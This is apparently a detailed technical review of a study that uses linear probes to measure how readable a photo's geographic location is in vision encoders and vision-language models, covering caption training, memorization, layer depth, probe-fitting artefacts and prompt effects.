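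The choice of images can matter more when the collections differ more. DINOv2-giant and Web-SSL DINO-1B have the same architecture and training method, and about the same number of training examples (1.9 and 2 billion). On landmarks, DINOv2-giant scores 0.48 and Web-SSL DINO-1B scores 0.39. DINOv2's 142 million training images include about 1.6 million photos from Google Landmarks, the source of the test photos, and 1.4 million street photos from Mapillary. DINOv2 was also trained partly at higher resolution, which may account for some of the difference. Even with these landmark and street photos in its training data, DINOv2-giant scores well below MetaCLIP-large.

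The two families also differ in their training objective. MetaCLIP matches pictures with captions, while Web-SSL DINO matches altered views of one picture, so the comparison changes the text and the objective together. The objective alone can have a large effect. Among models trained without text, DINOv2's method beats masked autoencoding by 0.15 at 300 million parameters and by 0.25 at one billion. A stricter test would use the contrastive objective twice on the same photos, pairing each photo with its caption in one run and with an altered copy of itself in the other.

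Captions helped select the training images for both the vision-only models and the models trained with text. Xu and colleagues kept an image only if its caption contained one of 500,000 words, phrases and article titles, taken mostly from Wikipedia. The comparison therefore measures what captions add during training, beyond their effect on which images were selected.

Fan and colleagues trained models that could settle most of these doubts. They trained CLIP models with one to seven billion parameters on the same two billion images as Web-SSL, in a single pass. On the question-answering tests, CLIP scored higher than Web-SSL at one billion parameters (52.3 against 49.0) and slightly lower at seven billion (53.0 against 53.9). They did not test location, so it is not known whether the advantage of text would also shrink with size on that task.

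### An earlier test with a fixed architecture

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had already compared models trained with and without text in *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?*. They built a dataset, WikiTiLo, of 6,296 Wikimedia Commons photos from 30 countries in eight world regions, choosing each photo by hand so that buildings, clothing, writing or other visible clues would reveal the place. They then trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder to predict the region and tested it on a tenth of the photos, about 630.

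A standard ResNet-50, an image classifier trained without captions, reached 54%. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 reached 72%, and the best model, a CLIP ViT-L/14 with input images 336 pixels wide, reached 93%. Guessing would give about 12.5%. The gap of 18 percentage points between the two ResNets is far too large to be chance with 630 test photos. Their architectures are nearly the same, but ResNet-50 is normally trained on about 1.3 million labelled photos, mostly of objects and animals, while CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The test therefore can't show whether the captions or the larger and more varied set of pictures made the difference.

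The same study also tested the models on sorting photos into four historical periods. CLIP's ResNet-50 led the standard ResNet-50 by only five points (86% against 81%). If CLIP had better features for every purpose, one might expect a larger lead on dates as well, although the easier task left less room for a large lead.

Training with text did not always help. ViLT, an early model that processes image patches and words in a single network, reached only 43% to 45% accuracy on regions, below the ResNet-50 trained without text. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its very simple method of turning patches into vectors. Accuracy among the CLIP models ranged from 72% to 93% depending on architecture, size and resolution, although they all learned from the same kind of captioned data.

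### Whether the probe favours text-trained models

Locatelli and colleagues also tried non-linear and pooled probes, but these did not help the vision-only models catch up, so the choice of probe alone does not seem to explain the gap. But the gap can disappear when there are far more photos to learn from. In the street-photo test by Astruc and colleagues, one CLIP model did slightly worse than DINOv2. Text may therefore make location easier to read from a few examples more than it adds information about location.

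### How captions could teach location

MetaCLIP trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and the model must match each image to its caption among all those in the batch. If one caption mentions a market in Marrakesh and another a market in Hanoi, the encoder can reduce its training error by responding to the lettering, goods or buildings that distinguish the two cities. A vision-only model may pick up the same details, but its training provides no signal that two very different-looking photos both come from Morocco.

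The way Xu and colleagues select data probably strengthens this effect. Their list of 500,000 entries includes about 61,000 titles of frequently viewed Wikipedia articles and every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, so it must contain many names of cities and landmarks. In the 400-million version, they also limit each entry to about 20,000 captions, whereas the word "photo" alone had 54 million matches before this step. Rarer entries keep all their captions, so captions that name a small town make up a larger share of the final collection than they do of the web. Xu and colleagues do not report how many captions name a place.

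CLIP's results on WikiTiLo show that it connects pictures with place names. Without training on WikiTiLo, the best CLIP model chose the right region for 88% of the photos and the right country for 73%. It compared each picture with phrases such as "a local photograph from" followed by a country and region. Twelve people who took the same test averaged 62% for region and 48% for country. An encoder trained without text would have no way to connect a photo with a place name such as "Kazakhstan".

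Captions could also help an encoder learn location without naming a place. A caption that names a bird species, for instance, helps the encoder recognize a bird that lives only in certain regions. The names of car models, airlines and football clubs could work the same way. This explanation would fit the matched comparison, in which captions help most with cars, other vehicles, and birds and insects, but nobody has tested it directly.

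Writing inside a picture can also help a model identify its location. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports that 54.6% of the images in LAION-2B, the collection of two billion image-caption pairs, contain visible text. Captions often repeat that text, so training rewards an encoder for reading it. Zhang and colleagues looked at which parts of a photo CLIP matched most closely with the name of its location. They found Chinese characters on a board in one photo and a banner with the word "Malaysian" in another.

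However, a model can learn to use visible text without captions. Fan and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter vision-only model on only images containing text, and its average on reading and chart tests rose from 26.8 to 33.2. When they used only images of charts, tables and documents, the average reached 40.4, compared with 36.1 for a CLIP model of the same size trained on the full collection. Part of CLIP's advantage on signs might therefore disappear if vision-only models were trained on more images containing text.

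The language of a caption can also be a clue to location, since Portuguese captions, for example, are more likely to accompany photos from Brazil or Portugal. This contributed little to MetaCLIP's scores, because Xu and colleagues kept only captions that their software identified as English.

### Memorized photos

Captions could also raise the scores if a model's training data included the test photos, because the model may have memorized some of them together with the places in their captions. The Flickr photos are older than all the models in the study and come with titles, descriptions and tags. *LiT* (2021) describes earlier work that used a subset of 15 million of them with English text.

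Memorizing individual photos would not by itself produce a high probe score. The probe applies the same weights to every photo, so a memorized photo from Lisbon helps only if its vector resembles those of other photos from the area. This could happen if the model associates the photo with the word "Lisbon" and represents nearby cities similarly. The probe would then be reading location from the model's representations of place names, even though the model had not inferred it from anything visible in the photo.

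To test for memorization, Locatelli and colleagues removed photos whose captions revealed the location and repeated the probes. Of their 200,000 Flickr photos, 17,634 had captions that named a country and 17 had captions with coordinates. Without these photos, no model's score on any image set fell by more than 0.025, and scores on some of the easiest sets, including streets, rose.

This test is weaker than it looks, because it removed only about 9% of the photos. Suppose a model had memorized the location of every removed photo perfectly, and its R² over all the photos was 0.50. If the removed photos were as widely spread as the rest, taking them out would lower the score only to about 0.45. The result shows that captions with country names can't account for a gap of 0.25 between LLaVA-1.5 and DINOv2-giant. But the filter kept captions that name a city or a landmark without its country,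 such as "Sunset in Lisbon" or "Eiffel Tower at night", which reveal the location more precisely than a country name does.

Locatelli and colleagues also point to their landmark set, which has no captions. This does not rule out memorization, since most of the photos come from Wikimedia Commons and may appear elsewhere on the web next to the landmark's name. The WikiTiLo photos also come from Wikimedia Commons, so memorization can't be ruled out for them either.

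*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports a more direct check. CLIP's developers searched its training data for copies of test photos and found copies of 21.5% of the photos in Country211, which come from the same Flickr collection as those in the probe study. The copies raised CLIP's accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, and many of their training captions did not mention the location. This makes memorization a less likely explanation for the scores of CLIP and of LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP encoder, though naming a country is a different task from predicting coordinates with a probe.

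Testing on new photos would show more clearly whether MetaCLIP's lead over Web-SSL comes from memorized pictures. MetaCLIP's training data end in early 2023, so its encoders cannot have memorized a photo taken in 2024. If the lead persisted on such photos, it would have to come from something more general. Researchers could also remove copies of the test photos from the training data, as LiT's developers did for their own tests. To find out which words matter, they could train two encoders on the same pictures, deleting all place names from the captions for one of them. If that encoder's location score dropped to the level of a vision-only model, the place names would explain the advantage. If the score stayed high, the more likely source would be the rest of the caption, such as the names of species, products and clubs.

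## Layer-by-layer readings without a text prompt

The scores reported so far come from each model's best layer. Locatelli and colleagues also plot the scores at every layer, first with a photo as the model's only input. They describe the curves in words but give no table of scores by layer, so it is easier to identify the part of a model where location is most readable than the exact layer.

### The depth curves

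In ViT and DINOv2, R² rises steadily with depth for every kind of photo shown and peaks near the last layer. In generative models, it rises and then levels off or falls. In LLaVA-1.5, it drops somewhat where the image passes from the encoder into the language model. Gemma 3 has the steepest decline. Its scores fall throughout the later layers for every kind of photo, and some end below zero. Asking for the location in a prompt largely prevents this decline.

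Based on the curves, Locatelli and colleagues recommend reading a vision-only model at its last layer and a generative model in the early layers of its language model. Later in the paper, however, they write that the best choice for models trained with text is unclear and varies. In their figures, the recommendation seems to fail for LLaVA-1.5, the model with the highest average score.

### Which part of the model scores best

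For a separate experiment, the study lists how many activations its probes used in each of five models. An encoder and a language model usually have layers of different widths, so readers can infer from these numbers which part of a generative model the activations came from.

| Model | Activations used | Width of encoder layers | Width of language-model layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 4,096 |
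| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 2,048 | 1,280 | 2,048 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3,584 | 1,280 | 3,584 |

These probes probably used each model's best layer. If so, that layer is inside the image encoder in LLaVA-1.5 and after the image encoder in the Qwen models.

The full results support this reading for LLaVA-1.5. It scores higher than CLIP-large on all 41 image sets, by 0.01 to 0.04. The pretrained 12B Gemma, by contrast, ranges from 0.09 below CLIP-large to 0.05 above it. The correlations between probes for different image sets are also nearly as high in CLIP-large (0.55 for latitude and 0.59 for longitude) as in LLaVA-1.5. One would expect a small, even lead from the same kind of encoder with sharper input. LLaVA-1.5 takes photos 336 pixels wide, compared with 224 for the standard CLIP-large.

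The three highest averages (LLaVA-1.5, MetaCLIP-huge and CLIP-large) would then all come from image encoders trained with captions. The highest average from a language model's layers would be Gemma's 0.44.

The study lists no widths for Gemma, but we can infer from the scores where the best layers are. All four Gemma models contain the same frozen encoder. The instruction-tuned 4B model averages 0.38 at its best layer, so the encoder can't score higher than 0.38. The other three models average 0.42 to 0.44, so their best layers must come after the encoder. Gemma's language model therefore makes location more readable before the signal fades.

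### The effect of the summary token

The difference between LLaVA-1.5 and the other two families may come partly from the token that the probe reads. LLaVA's CLIP encoder has a [CLS] token, and CLIP was trained to match that token's final vector with captions. The encoders of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL have no such token, and a probe on their last token reads the bottom-right patch of the photo.

That patch can represent the whole picture poorly. In 28 of the 32 layers of Qwen's encoder, a patch can attend only to patches within the same 112-by-112-pixel window, so it receives information from the rest of a larger photo in only four layers. Low scores in the encoder may therefore mean only that the location signal is in other patches. Averaging all patches before fitting the probe would be a simple check.

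The token also changes at the entrance to the language model. Without a prompt, the last token is whatever the input format puts at the end. In the standard software for these models, that is the corner patch again for LLaVA-1.5, a marker that closes the image for Qwen2.5-VL, and a line break after such a marker for Gemma 3. (A chat template would add further tokens, and the study doesn't state whether it used one.)

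A marker or line break enters the language model as the same vector for every photo, so a probe there can do no better than predict the mean location. Any location signal at that position a few layers later must have arrived through attention to the image positions. The rise in the early language-model layers of Qwen and Gemma can therefore reflect information moving between positions, without any new inference about the place.

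LLaVA-1.5 drops the [CLS] vector and passes only the 576 patch vectors to the language model. The close match with CLIP-large suggests that the probe reads [CLS] in the encoder. If it does, it switches at the boundary from a vector that summarizes the whole photo to the vector of one corner patch. This change of token could lower the score in the language model even if the patches together preserved all the location information.

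### Why scores rise in image encoders

The training objective may explain the steady rise in vision-only models. ViT is trained to predict the correct category from the final [CLS] vector, and DINOv2 is trained to match that vector to the output of a teacher network. Both objectives therefore favour a last layer that gathers information about the whole image. Identifying a location also tends to depend on combining clues, such as a building style and a type of road marking, and a network may need many layers to do this.

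Masked autoencoders partly test whether the training objective determines where location information ends up. They are trained to reconstruct patches, with no objective applied to [CLS], so if the objective does determine this, we would expect their location information to be in the patches. The pooled probes found no sign of this, though they could have missed it.

An encoder's intermediate layers can be better for some tasks than its last layer, even when the training objective acts on the last layer. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-billion-parameter encoder that Meta trained to match images and videos with captions. Its best features for reading text, answering questions, detecting objects and estimating depth are in intermediate layers, and the best layer differs by task. On tasks that require spatial detail, some of these layers rival DINOv2-giant.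 The researchers had to train the encoder further to bring such features to its output.

Contrastive training favors final vectors that contain information shared by the picture and its caption. Captions often mention places, so location may survive to the end of such an encoder better than depth or an object's exact position. Locatelli and colleagues list a width of 768 for CLIP-large, which fits this idea because the model's hidden layers have 1,024 activations, while the output vector that CLIP compares with captions has 768. The best reading may therefore come from the very end of the model, although the researchers could also have taken the number from a description of the model's output.

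Even for geographic tasks, the final layer can leave out useful information. *Beyond What's Shared* (2026) adds features from intermediate layers to the final output of contrastive models. With RANGE, a model for geospatial data, this raised the overall score on a set of classification and regression tasks from 0.822 to 0.859. The gain is modest, but it suggests that combining several layers may be worth trying when the best location estimate is needed.

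### Why scores fall in language models

Locatelli and colleagues suggest that, without a text prompt, generative models give low priority to geographic information because they don't need it to produce text. This explanation is a hypothesis, since the measurements show only that the probe's score falls with depth.

The last layers prepare the vector from which the model predicts its next word. When a photo comes with no question, the likely next words, perhaps the start of a description, are much the same for a beach in Brazil and a street in Japan. The final vector therefore need not differ much by location.

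*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides evidence of such a change in late layers, though for counting and with a question in the prompt. It uses pictures of familiar things, altered so that the true count differs from the usual one. Probes at the final prompt token estimate which count each layer encodes. When Qwen models wrongly gave the usual count, the true count had a probability above 50% in at least one reliable intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. The usual count became dominant only in later layers, so information from the picture can be readable in intermediate layers even when the model's answer doesn't reflect it.

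Another possible reason is that the image positions matter less in late layers. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, which, like LLaVA-1.5, joins a CLIP encoder to a Vicuna language model. They set the vectors at all image positions to zero at one layer and let the model continue. Doing this in early layers ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 had a negligible effect on their coherence. The researchers conclude that the information has moved to the text positions by then. However, their coherence score measures whether a description is well formed, so a fluent but inaccurate one could still score well.

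If image positions pass their information to the text tokens that follow, almost no tokens can receive it when a photo has no prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, the last token may itself be an image position. Probes on late layers would then be poorly suited to finding location, whether or not the model prioritizes location.

The score can also fall without any layer deleting the location signal. If later layers add large amounts of unrelated variation to the residual stream, the signal becomes a smaller part of the total. The probe then needs large weights to recover it, which the ridge penalty discourages. This dilution could explain a falling score, at least until the last layer. As Theodoridis and colleagues point out, only one linear map remains between the final normalized vector and the scores for the next word. Information that isn't linearly readable at that point can no longer influence that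 word.

### Scores below zero

Locatelli and colleagues take Gemma's negative scores to suggest that no linear mapping from its activations to coordinates exists, but a score far below 0 points to a problem with the fit. If no such mapping existed, cross-validation should select a very large λ, which shrinks the weights almost to zero. The probe should then predict roughly the mean coordinates for every photo and score about 0.

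One candidate is a search for λ that stopped too low. The study doesn't state which values the researchers tried. The default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, tries only 0.1, 1 and 10. How much damage a weak penalty can do follows from a standard result for regression without any penalty. If the best possible linear formula explains a share ρ² of the variance, and the activations follow a normal distribution, the expected score on new photos is roughly

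R² ≈ 1 − (1 − ρ²)(n − 1)/(n − d − 1)

where n is the number of training photos and d the number of activations. With n = 4,000 and no location signal at all (ρ² = 0), the score is about −0.3 for d = 1,024. It is −1.8 for d = 2,560, the width of the 4B Gemma's language model, and about −24 for d = 3,840, the width of the 12B version. Even if a linear formula could explain half of the variance, the probe on the 4B model would score about −0.4. A negative score is therefore compatible with a strong location signal.

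This can't be the whole explanation, because every layer of Gemma's language model has the same width and the early ones score well. The penalty would also have to become less effective with depth, which can happen if the activations grow. Ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized estimate along each independent direction in the activations by s²/(s² + λ), where s² is the sum of the training photos' squared activations along that direction. If the activations in a late layer are 100 times as large as in an early one, s² is 10,000 times as large, so λ must also be 10,000 times as large to have the same effect.

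Activations often grow in this way, because each layer adds to the residual stream. Theodoridis and colleagues found that the variance of activations can differ substantially between layers, which makes comparisons less reliable, so they rescaled each activation to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before fitting their probes. Locatelli and colleagues don't mention rescaling theirs.

Number precision may also contribute. Locatelli and colleagues ran Gemma, Qwen and LLaVA in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, and the image-only models in full precision. Between 512 and 1,024, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4, so if an activation has grown to about 1,000, a location signal that shifts it by 1 can be lost to rounding. This loss would occur inside the running model, and full precision might prevent it. Rounding alone could lower a well-penalized probe's score to 0 but not far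 below it, unless the regression also ran in low precision.

Refitting Gemma's probes with rescaled activations and a much wider range of λ would distinguish between these possibilities. Late-layer scores of about 0 would mean that the decline is real and only the negative values are an artefact. Scores well above 0 would mean that part of the decline is an artefact too.

### Width and the choice of layer

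Differences in width make probe scores harder to compare between an encoder and a language model. In LLaVA, the probe reads 1,024 activations in the encoder and 4,096 in the language model, but it trains on about 4,000 photos in both cases. Even with a good penalty, a probe with more inputs can fit more chance patterns, so it may score lower on the same location signal. This could explain some of LLaVA's drop, but not Gemma's decline within its language model, where the width doesn't change.

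Extra width doesn't seem to help much either. In the Qwen models, the 10% of activations with the largest probe weights are enough to reach about 90% of the best R². A fairer comparison would reduce every layer to the same number of dimensions before fitting the probe.

The researchers chose the best layer using the same test scores they reported, which makes the results slightly too high. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be one that chance has raised, and this effect grows with the number of layers compared. The researchers compared 68 layers for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 12 for CLIP-base. If all 68 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 2.4 standard errors, or 0.01 to 0.02 given the study's confidence intervals.

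The actual bias is probably smaller, because neighbouring layers hold similar activations and their probes are tested on the same photos. It can't explain the gap of 0.25 between LLaVA-1.5 and DINOv2-giant, but it could contribute to differences of 0.02 or 0.03, such as the Qwen models' small lead over CLIP-large on landmarks. The usual remedy is to choose the layer using one part of the photos and report its score on another. Anyone using these models for geolocation can choose a layer this way, which is safer than relying on a general rule about depth.

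### Layer studies of other visual properties

Other properties of a picture also become harder to read after the encoder in some models. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tested three generative models on simple scatter plots whose points each had a different combination of shape and colour. At every layer they fitted 16 linear probes, each predicting the chart coordinates of one kind of point, such as the red square. They fitted the probes on 1,200 plots and tested them on 400 others, in which the points had combinations of coordinates that did not appear in the fitting set.

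The probes located the points with 100% accuracy in the image encoders of all three models. In the language models, accuracy fell sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, rose gradually in LLaMA-3.2 but stayed below the encoder's level, and remained fairly high in InternVL3. The models' written answers followed a similar pattern. InternVL3 listed the coordinates of points almost perfectly even for crowded plots, while the accuracy of the other two fell to 20%. The drop between encoder and language model seems to reflect a practical difficulty in this task. However, reading a point's position from a chart differs from inferring a country from a picture of a street, because the axes and the point are both visible in the chart.

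The same study shows why reading a single token can be misleading. The researchers replaced the encoder vectors of the patches containing the points with vectors from another plot. At the first layer, this always changed the model's answer to match the other plot. It worked less often in deeper layers, because the relevant information had spread to other patches.

Visual information can fade at the image positions too, so probing the last token can't explain every decline. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measures how well the vectors at image positions separate objects from their background and match corresponding parts of different pictures. This information builds up in the language model and then drops in later layers. *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that the information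 needed to distinguish closely related categories tended to diminish in the language model and stayed more stable in the encoder. Geolocation often depends on similarly fine distinctions, such as those between the road signs of neighbouring countries.

Broader properties can remain readable through more layers. Rajaram and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the average of the hidden states at LLaVA-NeXT's image positions. The classifiers could identify the main object in a photo, out of 1,000 categories, throughout the language model, with accuracy comparable to that of classifiers on good image encoders. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that diagram properties readable in the encoder remain readable at the language model's image positions. Its tests include LLaVA-1.5 7B and the instruction-tuned 4B Gemma, two of the models in the location study. Probing these positions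 for geographic location would show whether the location signal fades there as well, or only at the last token.

In some models, information is easier to read after the vision encoder than inside it. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) uses greyscale photos to test whether probes can read what an object is and what colour it normally has, such as yellow for a banana. In two generative models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, this information is hard to read linearly in the encoder after joint training with the language model, and it reappears mainly at the connection between the encoder and the language model. Qwen's developers also trained its encoder together with its language model, so a similar process could help explain why location is most readable after the encoder in Qwen but not in LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder stayed frozen.

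The driving-scene probes of Theodoridis and colleagues show that late layers don't always lose visual information. The probes could detect a nearby pedestrian from the middle of the encoder to the last layer of the language model. When they identified which of a truck's indicator lights was on, their accuracy at short distances (rescaled so that chance is zero) jumped from roughly 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. However, the inputs included a question about the property being probed, unlike those for the unprompted location probes.

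## Prompt experiments

When a generative model is given only a photo, the location signal at its last token levels off or fades in the later layers. To test whether this happens because nothing in the input concerns location, Locatelli and colleagues added a question about place and probed every layer again.

### The five conditions

The first experiment used a single question asking LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 to guess the coordinates of several kinds of photo. A second experiment compared five conditions on landmark photos only, with separate probes for each.

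| Condition | Text added to the photo | How the text ends |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | None | No text |
| Random tokens | 20 tokens drawn at random for each photo | Differently for each photo |
| Coordinates | "Guess the latitude and longitude of this image", then an instruction to answer only with the two coordinates | Closing bracket |
| City and country | "What country and city was this picture taken in?", then an instruction to answer only with the names | Full stop |
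| Open question | "Where is this photo?" | Question mark |

With the coordinates question, Gemma's scores still decline somewhat in the later layers but no longer collapse. LLaVA's scores now rise through its language model. Qwen changes the most, reaching an R² of 0.88 on landmarks, compared with 0.74 for the 3B model and 0.75 for the 7B model at their best layers without a prompt. The unexplained share of variance falls by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12, which reduces the typical error by about 30%.

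In the second experiment, the questions about place raised the scores in the later layers, and the more explicit questions tended to raise them more. Twenty random tokens, about as many as the coordinates question contains, brought no significant gain over no prompt, so the length of the text alone can't explain the improvement. Locatelli and colleagues conclude that a relevant prompt may help a model retrieve location information from the image and refine it.

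The score of 0.88 is higher than any in the study's main comparison of models. That comparison used no prompts, so models trained with text outperform vision-only models even without a prompt about location.

### How a question changes the reading

Whether a prompt comes before or after the image determines what it can change. Locatelli and colleagues say they added prompt tokens but don't give the order. The image probably came first. Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, show the default template for LLaVA-1.5, which places the image before the question and ends with "ASSISTANT:". Most model cards, the documentation developers publish with their models, also recommend putting the image first, according to Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*.

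When the image comes before the question, the question can't affect the image encoder, which receives only the picture. It also can't affect the image positions in the language model, because causal attention prevents them from attending to later tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues confirmed this with a photo of a living room and two questions, one about the sport on television and one about the cat. In Qwen3-VL, the vectors at the image positions had a cosine similarity of 1.000 between the two questions at every layer. The same reasoning applies to Gemma 3, whose image tokens also can't attend to later text.

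Adding a prompt changes the position that the probe reads. The last token becomes the end of the question, or the end of the chat template if the researchers used one. In LLaVA, the last token without a prompt was probably an image patch. The new token enters the language model as the same vector for every photo, so it can get location information only through attention. LLaVA's curve therefore rises partly because this token starts with no information about the photo.

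Information from the picture seems to reach the answer mainly through the question tokens, which pass it on to the last token. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments that blocked attention between groups of tokens while a model answered questions about pictures. Preventing the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of the model's answer in two separate ranges of layers, by about 60% on average in the first. Preventing the last token from attending directly to the image had no significant effect in most tasks.

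Abhinandan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B, using 250 yes/no questions placed after their images. Blocking the last token's attention to the question lowered accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%, while blocking its attention to the image made no difference. Accuracy did not fall further because tokens between the question and the answer could still relay the question's content. These results also fit Rajaram and colleagues' finding that LLaVA-NeXT can write coherent descriptions without its image positions after layer 12.

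The question also affects which information reaches the last token. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, made this dependence explicit by approximating the language model with a linear formula for each question:

h ≈ b + J(v − v₀)

Here h is the vector at the last token, v is the average of the image vectors over an object in the picture, and v₀ is the average of v over a set of example images. The vector b and the matrix J depend on the question. J describes how a small change in the image vectors changes h, so it determines which properties of the picture affect the answer.

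The formula read an object's colour from the image vectors when the question was about colour, and its material from the same vectors when the question was about material. In tests with four options and few example images, it identified colours correctly 72.5% of the time and materials 78.9%, compared with 55.0% and 63.6% for ordinary linear probes. The experiments did not test geographic location, but a question about place could work the same way, giving a J that carries differences in location to the last token. The J from a question about colour might carry much less of this information.

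The vectors at the image positions are the same with or without the question, and attention can only move information they already contain. Qwen's rise from 0.75 to 0.88 must therefore come from the language model turning that information into a form that a linear probe can read more easily, not from a better representation of the photo at those positions. For a landmark, the model could do this by recognizing the building and recalling where it stands, which it could have learned from text alone. If this explains the gain, the gain should be larger for famous buildings than for places without well-known names, such as most beaches.

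### If the question came first

A question placed before the image could change the image vectors. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, studied this effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3 8B. They showed the models pictures of coloured shapes after questions such as "What shapes are above the green square?". For each shape, a linear probe on its image positions predicted whether that shape answered the question. Accuracy started near chance (50%) and peaked in the middle to late layers.

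In another experiment, Song and colleagues told the models to focus on each object's shape. Compared with a prompt that only described the objects, this strengthened the part of the image vectors that encodes shape much more than the part that encodes colour. Telling the models to focus on colour had the opposite effect. A question about location could also make location easier to read at the image positions, but only if it came before the image.

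Most of the change that a preceding question causes in the image vectors may have little to do with the question's content. When Abhinandan and colleagues put their two questions about the living room before the photo, the similarity between the resulting image vectors fell to 0.825 at the last layer. But compared with the photo alone, both questions had shifted the vectors in nearly the same direction, and only about 5% of the shift was specific to the question. This measurement comes from one photo, so the share could differ for others.

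The order of the prompt and image would also change which token the probe reads. Without a chat template, placing the prompt before the image would keep the last token the same as in the unprompted runs. A higher score could not then come from reading a different token, so this would be a cleaner test of whether a question changes the model's representation of the image.

However, models often answer worse when the question comes first. On NaturalBench, which gives credit only when a model answers all four questions in a group correctly, Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 27.7% of the groups with the question last and 10.2% with the question first. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the question came first, while Gemma 3 27B did about equally well either way. LLaVA's location scores rose, which would be somewhat surprising if Locatelli and colleagues had put the question first. This is another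 weak reason to think they put it last.

Anyone with the models could test whether the prompt changes the image vectors by comparing a prompted run with an unprompted one. The vectors should match at every layer if the prompt comes after the image and the text before the image is the same in both runs.

### Two different measurements

When the prompt asks for coordinates, a probe on a late layer may be reading the answer that the model is about to write. Without a question, the probe measures how much location information reaches the last token anyway. A model can do well on the first measurement and badly on the second, as Gemma does in its later layers. Choosing a single "best layer" from both kinds of curve would mix up the two measurements.

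Studies of other tasks support the view that the last token reflects the answer more in later layers. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) used linear probes to predict the correct answer from the hidden layers of models that answered questions about documents. Probe accuracy at the last token was low in the early layers and rose substantially in the higher ones for many models and tasks, while accuracy at the image tokens mostly stayed close to chance. If the image tokens came before the question, they could not have encoded any information as the answer to it.

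The late layers can also reflect a wrong answer, as they did in the counting tests of *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. Given a photo of the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas, for example, the middle layers might encode Nevada, based on the surroundings, while the late layers encode Paris because the model is about to write that city's coordinates. A probe trained on true coordinates would then make a large error at the late layers, even if it read the model's answer perfectly.

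The wording of the three questions fits this interpretation. The first two require an answer with only the coordinates or the names, so the location has to appear almost immediately. "Where is this photo?" allows an answer that begins with a phrase such as "This photo shows", which could be the same for every photo. Predicting the next word from the last token then requires less information about the place. But the questions also differ in length and final token, so the ranking alone doesn't establish that the probes are reading the answer.

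The next token alone can't explain the coordinates result either. If the model starts its answer with an opening bracket, as the prompt suggests, that token is the same for every photo. A high score at the last layer would then mean that the position also holds information about later parts of the answer. Scoring latitude and longitude separately would help test this. The requested answer gives latitude first, so a probe that mainly reads information about the next few tokens should predict latitude better than longitude, relative to the unprompted scores.

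Image positions can also hold information that no longer affects the answer. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) replaced the vectors at these positions with vectors from a picture with a different correct answer. In some late layers, this no longer shifted the answer consistently more than a control replacement did, although probes could still read the correct answer from the image positions. A location probe at an image position therefore measures something different from one at the end of a prompt. The prompted reading gives the best location estimate from Qwen, but it is less suitable for measuring what the image representation contains.

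### Missing controls

The five conditions do not include a fluent question unrelated to location. The random tokens differ from the location questions both in not mentioning location and in not forming a sentence. Any normal question might cause the model to move information about the picture to the last token, including details unrelated to the question.

Yu and Lee gave models photos of dogs with the question "Does this image show an animal?" and kept only the photos for which the answer was yes. They then trained a linear classifier at each layer to identify the breed from the last token. The classifiers could pick up differences between breeds, even though the question and answer were the same for every breed. Location might also be readable after a question about animals.

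Testing this would require only one more set of probes. If Qwen also scored 0.88 on landmarks after the question about animals, the gain would come from answering questions in general, whereas a score near 0.75 would mean that the request for a location matters. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), a model answers in one word whether a particular object is in the picture, and probes on that output test for properties of other objects not mentioned in the question. Researchers could adapt this design to location by asking whether a photo contains a car and then probing for coordinates.

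Song and colleagues used controls of this kind in their study of coloured shapes. They removed the question, replaced it with a description of the objects in the picture, or replaced it with a description of objects that were not there. The probe stayed at chance at every layer in all three cases, so fluent text about objects was not enough to produce the effect. The location study did not include such controls.

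Another weakness of random tokens as a control is that each photo received a different set, so the last token varied for reasons unrelated to location. This adds noise to the probe's input activations and could hide a real gain. Giving every photo the same random tokens would avoid this noise.

A second missing control is a comparison at the same token position. Researchers could end both the prompted and the unprompted input with "ASSISTANT:" and probe the colon in each. Any difference in score would then come from the question rather than from a change of token. They would also need to keep the text before the image the same, because even a general system prompt can alter the image vectors. In Qwen3-VL, Abhinandan and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.91 at layer 18 between image vectors with and without such a prompt.

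This control matters especially for Gemma, whose negative scores without a prompt probably come from a problem with fitting the probe. The activations at the end of a question may be easier to fit than those at the line break after an image, for example because they are smaller. In that case, part of Gemma's apparent recovery would be a numerical effect. Refitting the probes with rescaled activations in both conditions would show how much of the difference remains.

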